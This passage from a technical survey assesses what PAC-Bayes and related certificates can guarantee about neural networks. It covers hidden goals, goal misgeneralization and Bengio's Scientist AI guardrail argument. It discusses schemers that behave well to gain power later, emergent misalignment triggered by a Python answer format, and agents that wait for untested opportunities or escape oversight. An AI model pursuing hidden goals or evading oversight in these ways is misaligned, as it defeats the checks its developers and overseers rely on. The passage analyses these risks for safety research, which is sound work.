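Instead of dividing up the queries, a developer can divide up the mistakes. Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound* (2024), sort every pair of a predicted and a correct answer into one of M types. Let r̂ be the list of the types' frequencies on the sample under Q, and R the list of their true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

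$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat r_j \ln\frac{\hat r_j}{R_j} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(\xi/\delta)}{n},$$

where ξ depends only on n and M. The left side extends the coin divergence from two outcomes to M. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) had already bounded the difference between the observed and true tables of mistakes, but in a form that made it hard to extract limits on individual types.

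The joint bound is useful when nobody knows in advance how serious each type of mistake will be. In a medical test, for example, the seriousness of a missed disease relative to a false alarm may change after deployment. The bound limits the expected loss for all possible weightings of the mistakes at once, so the developer can change the weighting without retraining the network or correcting the certificate.

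The drawback is that the logarithmic term grows roughly in proportion to M. Ten digits give 100 pairs of predicted and correct answers, which in the running example raises the logarithmic term from 9.1 to about 365 nats and the limit on the overall error rate from 8.7 to about 9.5 percent. If no network from Q classified a 4 as a 9 in the sample, the bound limits this mistake to 4.6 percent of all queries. Since about a tenth of the digits are 4s, the mistake could still affect up to 46 percent of them under the r/π rule.

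A union bound over 100 separate certificates would give a slightly lower limit for this mistake, 3.9 percent. But the 90 such limits, one for each possible mistake, add up to more than 100 percent. The joint bound avoids this because it rules out all the mistakes reaching their individual limits at once. Neither approach shows which 4s are likely to be misread.

For losses with more than two values, tail risk measures how bad the worst cases are. The conditional value at risk at level α is the average loss on the worst share α of queries:

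$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_{\mu}\left\{\mu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{loss}-\mu,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Two systems that recommend drug doses can have the same average loss, 0.18, but different tail risks. At α = 0.1, the tail risk is 0.18 if the loss is 0.18 for every patient, but 0.9 if the loss is 0.1 for 90 percent of patients and 0.9 for the rest. But with the 0-1 loss, the tail risk is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1, so a tail bound adds nothing to the r/π rule.

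*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) bounds the tail risk of networks drawn from Q. As printed, the bound cannot hold in general, because the left side averages each network's tail risk over Q, while the right side first averages the networks' losses on each example and then computes the tail risk on the sample. Suppose each network errs on a different tenth of the inputs, spread so evenly that a tenth of the networks err on any given input. At α = 0.1, every network has a tail risk of 1, so the left side is 1. The averaged loss is 0.1 on every input, so its tail risk is 0.1. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero, and the printed bound approaches 0.1 as the sample grows.

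Mhammedi and colleagues also describe a bound, based on an older technique of McAllester's, that avoids this problem by averaging the networks' own tail risks on both sides. It adds a square-root term with αn in place of n, because only the worst fraction α of the examples carries information about the tail. In the running example, this term alone is about 1 when α is 4 percent, so the bound is useless for smaller α.

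### Small changes to ordinary inputs

An attacker can slightly change an ordinary input to cause a wrong answer. The adversarial risk is the probability that a query drawn from D lies within distance R of an input that the network gets wrong. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) reports useful certificates for this risk on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

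Checking every nearby input is infeasible for most networks, so Mustafa and colleagues use randomized smoothing. The smoothed network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Shifting the input a little changes the shares of the answers only a little. Let p₁ be the share of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The answer stays the same within distance R if

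$$\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2) \ge \frac{2R}{\sigma}.$$

If R equals σ and there are only two possible answers, the more common one needs a share of at least 84 percent.

Mustafa and colleagues count a training example as an error if the answer is wrong or fails this test. The Seeger-Maurer bound then turns this error rate into a limit on the adversarial risk of the randomized predictor. In practice, the developer also has to correct for sampling both the networks and the input noise. The modified loss still lies between 0 and 1, so the disintegrated bound can certify a single drawn network in the same way. The developer must deploy the smoothed version of that network, which runs the original many times per query.

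This certificate can exclude some failures that the ordinary one does not. Suppose 20 percent of ordinary queries lie within distance R of a set of inputs whose total probability is 10⁻⁹. If the network errs on that set, its adversarial risk is at least 20 percent, so a valid adversarial certificate of 8.7 percent rules out those errors. It does not rule out errors on rare inputs that are far from ordinary ones. The r/π rule also applies to adversarial risk, so all the vulnerable queries could belong to one small class.

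### Every input in a region

All the guarantees so far depend on how likely the inputs are. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead choose a region T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. They then ask what share of a weight distribution meets the requirement at every point of the region:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \Pr_{w\sim Q}\big(\text{network } w \text{ gives an output in } S \text{ for every } x \in T\big).$$

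They work with approximate Bayesian posteriors, but the method applies to any Q for which one can compute the probability of a box of weights. The definition doesn't use a distribution over inputs, so an input with probability 10⁻⁹ counts as much as any other in the region.

The method finds a lower limit on this share by drawing a set of weights from Q and building a box around it, with an interval for each weight. It then bounds the output as the input ranges over T and the weights range over the box. For example, if an input coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its weight between −0.5 and 0.5, their product lies between −0.55 and 0.55. The method adds up such intervals and passes them through each layer. If the final intervals lie inside S, every network in the box meets the requirement on all of T. Repeating this gives many safe boxes, and if they don't overlap, the sum of their probabilities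 under Q is a certified lower limit on the safe share. Wicker and colleagues computed useful limits for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes, in tests that included handwritten digits and a system for avoiding aircraft collisions.

Suppose the result is 97 percent and S contains only outputs that give the correct answer. Then a network drawn from Q has at least a 97 percent probability of being right at every point of T. Any network whose weights lie inside one of the safe boxes is certain to be right at every point of T, including the mean network if its weights lie inside one. For any single query in T, the randomized predictor is right with a probability of at least 97 percent, and a majority vote over Q is always right.

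The method works best when Q is narrow. With a million weights, a box centered on the mean contains half of Q's probability only if it extends about five standard deviations in both directions for every weight. The network has to meet the requirement throughout that box, even for combinations of extreme weights that Q almost never produces. A developer who also wants a good PAC-Bayes certificate therefore needs a trained prior, which lets Q be narrow without raising the bound much.

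A low result does not show that the networks are unsafe, because the intervals may exaggerate how much the output can vary. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) notes that exact calculation is infeasible even for moderately sized networks, and gives two algorithms with provably tighter lower limits. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adjusts the size of the boxes to the spread of each weight and lets the boxes overlap, correcting for weights counted twice.

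The developer also has to describe the region and the acceptable outputs mathematically. This is practical for a range of sensor readings or small changes to one labeled image. It is much harder for all the ways people might ask a language model for medical advice, and the correct answer may depend on the wording.

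## Checking whether the certificate covers failures that serve a hidden goal

A goal-relevant failure is an error that is part of a pattern serving an aim the developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a simple case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

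If someone had tested this agent on 10,000 fresh levels with the coin in its usual place and it had never failed, the certificate would have limited its failure rate to 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. That limit would have been correct for levels of that kind, but useless once the coin moved.

A certificate covers failures that serve a hidden goal only if the loss counts the harm, the deployment data resemble the certified data, and each unit of data is long enough to contain the whole failure. The coin certificate meets the first and third conditions, since it counts a missed coin as a failure and covers a complete level, but its deployment data do not resemble the certified data.

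### What the loss counts

A certificate limits the average of one loss function, so any harm that this loss ignores can occur at any rate. If the loss counts only wrong answers, a model that always answers correctly while leaking a user's data has a risk of zero.

Losses based on approval are especially weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to human evaluators without becoming more accurate. A certificate for the evaluators' approval would still have improved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same concern about agents, since feedback may reward them for appearing to have completed a task.

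*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no formal objective can capture a developer's intent perfectly. This is a smaller problem for certification than for training, because the certified loss can differ from the training loss and only has to register particular harms, such as a collision or an unauthorized payment.

If another model labels responses as harmful, the limit on harm must include that model's error rate. A harmful response is either flagged or misjudged, so the harm rate is at most the flagged rate plus the judge's error rate. With a limit of 2 percent on flagged responses and the 16 percent limit for the 80-bit safety judge described earlier, the limit on harm is 18 percent. This assumes that the judge's certificate applies to the responses of the model under test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment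 changes substantially when different judges score the same outputs.

### Two networks with the same risk

Let w and v be two networks. Their risks can differ only through inputs on which their answers differ, so

$$|R(w) - R(v)| \le \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(w \text{ and } v \text{ answer differently on } x\big).$$

If the two networks agree on every input that the certified distribution D can produce, the right side is zero. They then have the same risk, the same empirical risk on every sample from D and the same held-out certificate, however they behave on other inputs, so more data from D cannot distinguish them. The altered network in the previous section had a tiny chance of being exposed by a rare input from D, but here that chance is zero.

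*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both lead to the same optimal behavior under every training distribution. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the environment is ambiguous between "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level". The paper shows that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

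### Whether the prior can tell them apart

The KL term depends on the weights themselves, so it could in principle distinguish two networks that answer alike. A developer would need a prior that gives very little probability to networks with hidden goals. Let G be the set of such networks. Sorting weights into "in G" and "not in G" cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(Q(G)\,\|\,P(G)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

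This inequality is attractive because it limits the share of hidden-goal networks in Q without any deployment data, and it would cover their behavior everywhere. If the prior probability of G is one in a million and the divergence is 5 nats, at most 41 percent of draws from Q are in G. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require a divergence below about 0.08 nats. With the running example's 2,000 nats, the inequality allows every draw to be in G unless the prior probability of G is below about 10^(−869).

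One candidate for such a prior is one that penalizes long computations. *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training favors schemers, models that behave well only in order to gain power later. One consideration is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave, so this prior might disfavor it.

The practical reasons not to rely on the KL term are much stronger. Nobody can calculate P(G), because nobody can recognize the members of G from their weights. The priors that give good certificates are also trained, and if that training instilled the hidden goal, P(G) may be close to 1. Q's divergence from P is then small because both distributions concentrate on networks with that goal.

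Priors that favor simplicity may even reward the wrong network. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple misaligned solution U with a complex intended solution V. Let ℓ be the average log loss of each solution, and λ its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower in broad, flat regions of weight space. Up to smaller terms, the Bayesian posterior's log-odds for U over V are

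$$\ln\frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx n\,(\ell_V - \ell_U) + (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\ln n.$$

The loss term grows faster with n than the complexity term, so the intended solution eventually has higher posterior probability than the misaligned one, though this can take a lot of data. If the intended solution's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per example and its learning coefficient is higher by 50, the misaligned solution has higher Bayesian posterior probability until n reaches about 670,000.

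The misaligned solution has roughly the same advantage in the divergence of a Q concentrated around it. With 50,000 examples, that divergence would be about 541 nats lower than for the intended solution. If the misaligned solution had the running example's certificate of 8.7 percent, the intended solution would have a certificate of 10.0 percent at the same error rate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training need not find the solutions with the most Bayesian posterior probability, although in one study of small transformers it moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one in a similar way.

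*Scheming AIs* also discusses a counting argument that schemers may be likely because so many different goals would lead to scheming. It warns against confusing the simplicity of that whole set of goals with the simplicity of any one of them. This distinction matters here because the divergence for a group of networks depends on the group's total prior probability, so hidden-goal networks could have a small divergence as a group even if each one is complex.

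Finally, a harmful change can be very small. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model misbehave on unrelated questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, such an adapter takes 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. The two-bit LLaMA2 model with 7 billion weights takes 14 billion bits to describe. Adding the adapter would raise the complexity part of its error certificate by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

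### How much shift a certificate survives

The certificate is about D, but deployment may follow another distribution D′. Suppose no example is more than B times as likely under D′ as under D. Reweighting the errors then gives

$$R_{D'}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{D'(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\;\text{loss}\right] \le B\,R_D(w).$$

A certificate of 8.7 percent becomes 17.4 percent at B = 2 and 95.7 percent at B = 11. From B = 12 on, it exceeds 100 percent and is vacuous. The held-out certificate of 2.25 percent stays below 100 percent up to B = 44. The r/π rule from the previous section is the special case B = 1/π, because restricting deployment to a class with share π makes each member of that class 1/π times as likely.

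A moderate change in the mix of topics may keep B small. But B is infinite if deployment prompts contain any feature that certified prompts never had, such as a later date or the name of a new tool. Even if that feature is irrelevant to the task, a network can behave differently when it is present.

The network can also cause the shift. Maier and colleagues describe how a recommendation system changes its users' behavior, which changes the data it later receives. An agent does this within a single task, because each action affects what it sees next. Measuring D′ then requires deploying that agent or a faithful simulation of it.

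### Bounds that use unlabeled deployment data

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, try to do better when a developer has labeled examples from D and unlabeled inputs from D′. They start from the relation behind the second-order bound for votes: with two classes, the risk of the randomized predictor is half the disagreement rate d plus the tandem loss T. The developer can estimate d under D′ without labels. One of their bounds is

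$$R_{D'}(Q) \le R_D(Q) + \tfrac12\,|d_{D'} - d_D| + |T_{D'} - T_D|.$$

The last term requires labels from deployment. Germain and colleagues assume that it is small and neglect it in their learning algorithm. Their other bound removes the need for deployment labels by reweighting the tandem loss under D:

$$R_{D'}(Q) \le \tfrac12\,d_{D'} + \beta_q\,T_D^{\,1-1/q} + \eta, \qquad \beta_q = \left(\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\frac{D'}{D}\right)^{q}\right]\right)^{1/q}.$$

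As q goes to infinity, β becomes the largest density ratio, which is the B of the simple calculation. The term η covers examples that D can never produce, and is at most their probability under D′. If only the frequencies of inputs change and the correct answers stay the same, one can estimate β and η from unlabeled data. Otherwise they are unknown, and Germain and colleagues treat β as a setting to tune and assume that η is small. These choices are reasonable for training a classifier, but a certificate that leaves out an unknown term is not valid.

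Even the disagreement under D′ can't be measured before deployment, and after deployment it still misses the failures that matter most here. Suppose every network in Q is right on all certified data, but all of them give the same wrong answer on 30 percent of deployment inputs, none of which D can produce. The networks never disagree, so every measurable term is zero. The entire 30 percent is in the tandem-loss difference in the first bound and in η in the second.

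Disagreement does help if the networks learned different goals. If half of them failed on those inputs and the other half did not, two random draws would disagree on 15 percent of deployment inputs, and the problem would be detectable without labels. Draws from a narrow Q around one trained network will probably share its goal, so disagreement among networks trained separately from different random seeds should be a better warning sign.

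### Networks that score alike and behave differently

Researchers have long known that models with equal test scores can behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data do not single out one solution, and the many solutions with equally low loss can generalize differently.

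*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the source of the coin experiment, showed that the differences can look like different goals. Its agents learned games from Procgen, a benchmark of randomly generated levels designed to produce robust skills, and failed in slightly modified versions. In another experiment, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and later went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting every key when there were twice as many keys as chests, even though half the keys were useless. More varied training levels can reduce the problem.

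Brown and Young (2026) measured such preferences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, and trained some on two different objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24. The training mazes contained only one object, so nothing in training determined which of two objects an agent should choose.

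Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A certificate for reaching the final training object would not cover any of these choices. But the training history helped predict them, so a developer who knows that history has evidence that the certificate leaves out.

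Fine-tuned language models show the same gap. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two older OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

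| Model | Plain questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect. Suppose 1 percent of the certified prompts used the Python format. For the 90 percent mixture, GPT-4o's overall rate of misaligned answers would be at most about 0.65 percent. If a company deployed the model as a coding tool that always used this format, the rate would be 25 percent. The B rule would have allowed for up to 65 percent, but only if someone had known that B was 100.

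The random seed also affects a network's behavior. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, had harmfulness scores that ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models that differ only in their seed agree more on frequent words, which get most of the weight in an average over tokens, than on infrequent ones.

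Other results suggest that models with the same training loss vary less in their general behavior than the theory allows. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that matched the others' training loss but was clearly better aligned on general questions, and found none. In most of their experiments, lower loss on the narrow data went with more misalignment elsewhere. A better certificate on the narrow data would then have accompanied worse behavior in general, so these results offer little reassurance to someone relying on a certificate.

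The size of these effects is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but much of that improvement depended on the length of the responses. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for hidden behavior. It is more reliable to include the suspected conditions in the certified data, with enough examples of each to certify it separately.

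### Making the unit of data long enough

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. If the average harm rate per step is r and a task has H steps, the share of tasks with at least one harmful step can be as high as H times r. A certificate of 0.1 percent per step therefore still allows a harmful step in every task of 1,000 steps.

Certifying steps separately can also miss the harm. An agent could copy a confidential file into its messages one word at a time, and every step may count as harmless if the loss is computed on each message alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions. Models that check individual steps have worked mainly in mathematical reasoning, which does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

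The solution is to treat a whole episode as one example. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) does this for robots. Each example is an environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. The robot acts in it for one episode, and the loss is 1 if it collides or drops the object and 0 otherwise. The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because the theorem only requires the environments to be independent draws from one distribution. The Seeger-Maurer bound then applies unchanged, with n as the number of environments.

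The table gives their certified limits at 99 percent confidence and the failure rates they measured in new environments, both in percent. The certificates cover randomized controllers.

| Task | Training environments | Certified limit | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate controllers | 100 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate controllers | 1,000 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
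| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate controllers | 10,000 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Ground vehicle, controller with 10 parameters | 100 | 22.4 | 7.5 |
| Robot arm, neural network | 2,000 | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| Drone, 100 candidate controllers | 1,000 | 11.4 | 10 |

These limits are useful and need little data, but a held-out test, where available, would again give tighter ones. The robot arm failed on 180 of 1,000 new objects, and that result alone puts an upper limit of about 21 percent on its failure rate at the same confidence.

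The drone certificate depends on how well the simulated environments represent real ones. It was computed from simulated flights, while the failure rate was measured on 20 real flights, two of which failed. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28 percent at 95 percent confidence, so it can't confirm that the 11.4 percent limit holds outside the simulator. Using real episodes instead of simulated ones avoids this problem, but Majumdar and colleagues suggest it only for tasks like grasping, where failures are not dangerous.

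They also derived a certificate that allows for a limited shift. If the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution is at most b nats, then

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_{D'}(Q)\,\|\,R_D(Q)\big) \le b.$$

Majumdar and colleagues tested this with obstacles that were larger in deployment than in training, a shift of 0.0819 nats. With 5,000 training environments, the limit was 19.7 percent and the measured failure rate was 8.2 percent. The same shift would raise the running example's certificate from 8.7 to 22 percent, and a shift of 2.44 nats would make it vacuous. They could calculate the shift because they had designed both distributions. A developer who doesn't know the deployment distribution has to assume a value for b.

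Another response to this problem is to train for the worst environment instead of the average one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it minimizes the largest expected regret over a set of environments. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution. The guarantee covers only the environments that the designer included.

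To produce an episode certificate for a language-model agent, the developer would draw tasks at random from actual use, run the agent on each task to the end, and check the complete record for harm. If 3,000 tasks produced no harm, the harm rate would be at most 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This bound would cover harm from a hidden goal as well as from ordinary mistakes, without anyone having to identify the goal. It would still allow up to 1,000 harmful tasks in a million similar ones. It would not cover an agent that waits for an opportunity that never arises in the tested tasks.

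If a harmful plan could extend over a month of daily tasks, each episode has to cover a month. The same 3,000 daily tasks then make up only 100 independent episodes, and a perfect record bounds the harm rate at 3 percent of episodes.

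## Judging a safety argument about a distribution of trained predictors

Some safety arguments put an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous network. The owner of a finished network then has to work out what that limit implies about that particular network. The Scientist AI, proposed by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rests on an argument of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals. It could help scientists, or serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

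### Averaging over theories with one set of weights

The Scientist AI's Bayesian posterior is a distribution over theories of the world, not over network weights. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests writing each theory as a computer program and giving it a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length. Bayes' rule then favors the theories that explain the data well. The system answers a question by averaging the theories' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

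Suppose two theories about a new drug remain plausible. Under the first, which has a posterior probability of 90 percent, the risk of serious harm is 1 percent. Under the second, which has a posterior probability of 10 percent, the risk is 60 percent. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 6.9 percent.

Nobody can compute such an average over all programs, so Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate it. This inference network has one fixed set of weights. If it never learned to account for the second theory, it outputs 1 percent instead of 6.9 percent. Bengio calls this a missing mode and considers it the most serious kind of error, because the network then gives a confident but wrong estimate of harm. Missing modes are also hard to find, since sampling theories from the network will almost never produce one that the network assigns almost no probability.

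Averaging over weights would not fix this. If every network in a learned distribution Q had missed the second theory, their average answer would still be 1 percent.

The loss determines what a PAC-Bayes bound over the weights would add to the safety argument. Where outcomes become known, the loss can be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so the methods described earlier can bound its average for the randomized predictor or for one drawn network. The bound would be valid even if every theory were wrong. But if harm occurs in one case in 1,000, a network that always predicts a probability of zero has an average loss of 0.001, so a low bound may be almost no evidence that a network predicts rare harm well.

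In small problems, a computer can calculate the exact posterior, and the loss can count how often the network departs from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable definition, in which an answer is overconfident at level ρ if the network's probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior's probability is more than ρ away from the same end. At ρ = 0.1, the network is overconfident if it puts a risk at 4 percent when the posterior puts it at 15 percent. If a held-out test on 3,000 random queries found no overconfident answers, the share of such answers would be at most 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

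Bengio and colleagues give no finite limit of this kind. They assume that the network's answers approach the exact posterior on nearly all deployment queries as training continues, and conclude that the share of overconfident answers goes to zero. They describe this guarantee as distributional and note that, after any finite amount of training, some rare queries may still get overconfident answers. A PAC-Bayes bound would put a number on the share, but because of the r/π rule, rare queries could still get overconfident answers. Nor would it show that the theories are right or that the network has no hidden goal.

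### From a unique optimum to a limit on dangerous predictors

The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty* is about how training selects among imperfect inference networks, called predictors. A predictor receives a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Most text is recorded in the training data as claims, to discourage the predictor from imitating people's goals. For instance, a flat-earth text is recorded as the fact that a certain society made a certain statement in 2025. Training starts from random weights, not from an existing language model.

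Let f be one predictor (the paper's symbol is Q) and let P_n be the exact Bayesian posterior after n data records. The first step requires a training objective J with a unique optimum:

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(f) > 0 \text{ for every other } f.$$

The paper states this as a requirement but gives no finished algorithm that meets it. If training reached zero, the earlier argument about networks with equal risk would no longer hold, because J depends on the answer to every query. Real training samples only some queries and stops above zero, so two predictors can still agree on every sampled query and differ on others.

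In the second step, the designers define danger by choosing a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, gives an example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 percent probability. It also estimates that releasing this number has a 30 percent chance of causing harm, so the system returns no prediction.

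A predictor that understates harm can pass its own check, so the definition of danger uses the exact posterior instead:

$$a_H(f) = \max\Big\{0,\; \mathrm{logit}\,P_n\big(H \mid \text{deploy } f \text{ with its guardrail}\big) - \mathrm{logit}\,P_n\big(H \mid \text{never answer}\big)\Big\}.$$

A predictor is dangerous if a_H(f) exceeds a limit A_safe that the designers set. If the probability of H is 0.1 percent when the system never answers, A_safe = 1 allows that probability to rise to 0.27 percent. Because harm is assessed using P_n, a predictor can count as safe even if it causes harm that could not have been expected from the data.

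The third step sorts predictors into narrow loss bands by J. Let μ be the distribution of predictors at random initialization, ν_t their distribution after t training steps, and B the set of dangerous predictors. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band under μ.

The fourth step is the no-large-enrichment assumption. It requires a finite constant C_bad such that, at every step t and in every loss band ℓ that training reaches,

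$$\nu_t(B \mid \ell) \le C_{\text{bad}}\;\mu(B \mid \ell).$$

Training may move predictors to lower bands to any extent, but within a band it may multiply the share of dangerous predictors by at most C_bad. Training must also never produce a kind of predictor that had probability zero at initialization.

Theorem 5.26 follows by averaging over the bands:

$$\nu_t(B) = \sum_{\ell} \nu_t(\ell)\,\nu_t(B \mid \ell) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

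If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000, but if C_bad is a million, the bound is 100 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows from the assumption by simple algebra, so the safety argument depends on the size of the two constants.

### Arguments for a small R_shell

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and a harm that occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, a share of 10^(−20,000) would make all of them. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

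The assumption of independence is the weak point, because the same weights produce all of a network's answers. If one tendency, such as trusting calm-sounding messages, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1 percent of the predictors in the band had it, then 1 percent of them would be dangerous.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version, in which a predictor's deviation from P_n is a direction in a d-dimensional space and m of the dimensions matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the harmful dimensions contain an average share m/d of the squared deviation, and much larger shares are exponentially rare. If d is one million, m is 100 and a predictor becomes dangerous at a share of 1 percent, the formula limits the dangerous fraction to about e^(−18,100). According to the appendix, this advantage can collapse if harmful deviations line up with flat directions of the loss,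 which contain most of the predictors in a band. A shared tendency behind many errors could have that effect.

R_shell also depends on whether P_n itself is safe. Suppose every answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of H and α is 0.02, so the guardrail releases them all. If the effects add together, 1,000 answers raise the probability of H from 0.1 percent to about 96 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a_H(P_n) is at most A_safe. If that assumption were false, the lowest loss bands would probably consist mostly of dangerous predictors, and R_shell would be close to 1.

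### Arguments for a small C_bad

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. A dangerous predictor has to make a particular set of errors about harm while staying accurate enough to keep its loss low. No training signal selects for such predictors, so training could favor them only if something the optimizer responds to, such as gradients or curvature, happened to correlate with danger.

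One of the paper's examples shows what the formal version of the condition excludes. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the released forecast sets the probability of a move right to a value between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one to give. Swapping left and right throughout the future leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two sides as mirror images. Such a predictor cannot steer the marker toward +5 from every position, because it would also have to steer it toward −5, but it could still steer the marker toward zero. The paper imposes this symmetry on the training process rather than on each predictor, since an imperfect predictor will make lopsided errors.

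The lack of a direct signal makes strong enrichment less likely but does not limit its size. The emergent misalignment described earlier shows that training can strengthen a broad harmful tendency without rewarding its effects, since fine-tuning on insecure code does not reward the consequences of a model's answers. The comparison with the Scientist AI is imperfect, because its data and random starting weights are meant to avoid the imitation of human text that the fine-tuned models had already learned.

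Bengio and colleagues propose a test for this. Researchers would take predictors with similar loss and check whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state predict which ones fall in a stand-in for the dangerous set. If they do, that would indicate a large C_bad.

They also state that neither constant can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Even with perfectly random sampling from a band, researchers would have to draw about 3 million predictors and find none dangerous to conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most one in a million is dangerous. They could not collect such a sample by randomly initializing networks and keeping those with low loss, because random initialization almost never produces one.

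The paper also gives a limit result that does not need the no-large-enrichment assumption. As computation grows, the predictor approaches P_n, so it is safe in the limit if P_n is safe and the convergence includes the queries that matter for harm. The result gives no bound for a network after a finite amount of training.

### Replacing C_bad with a KL divergence

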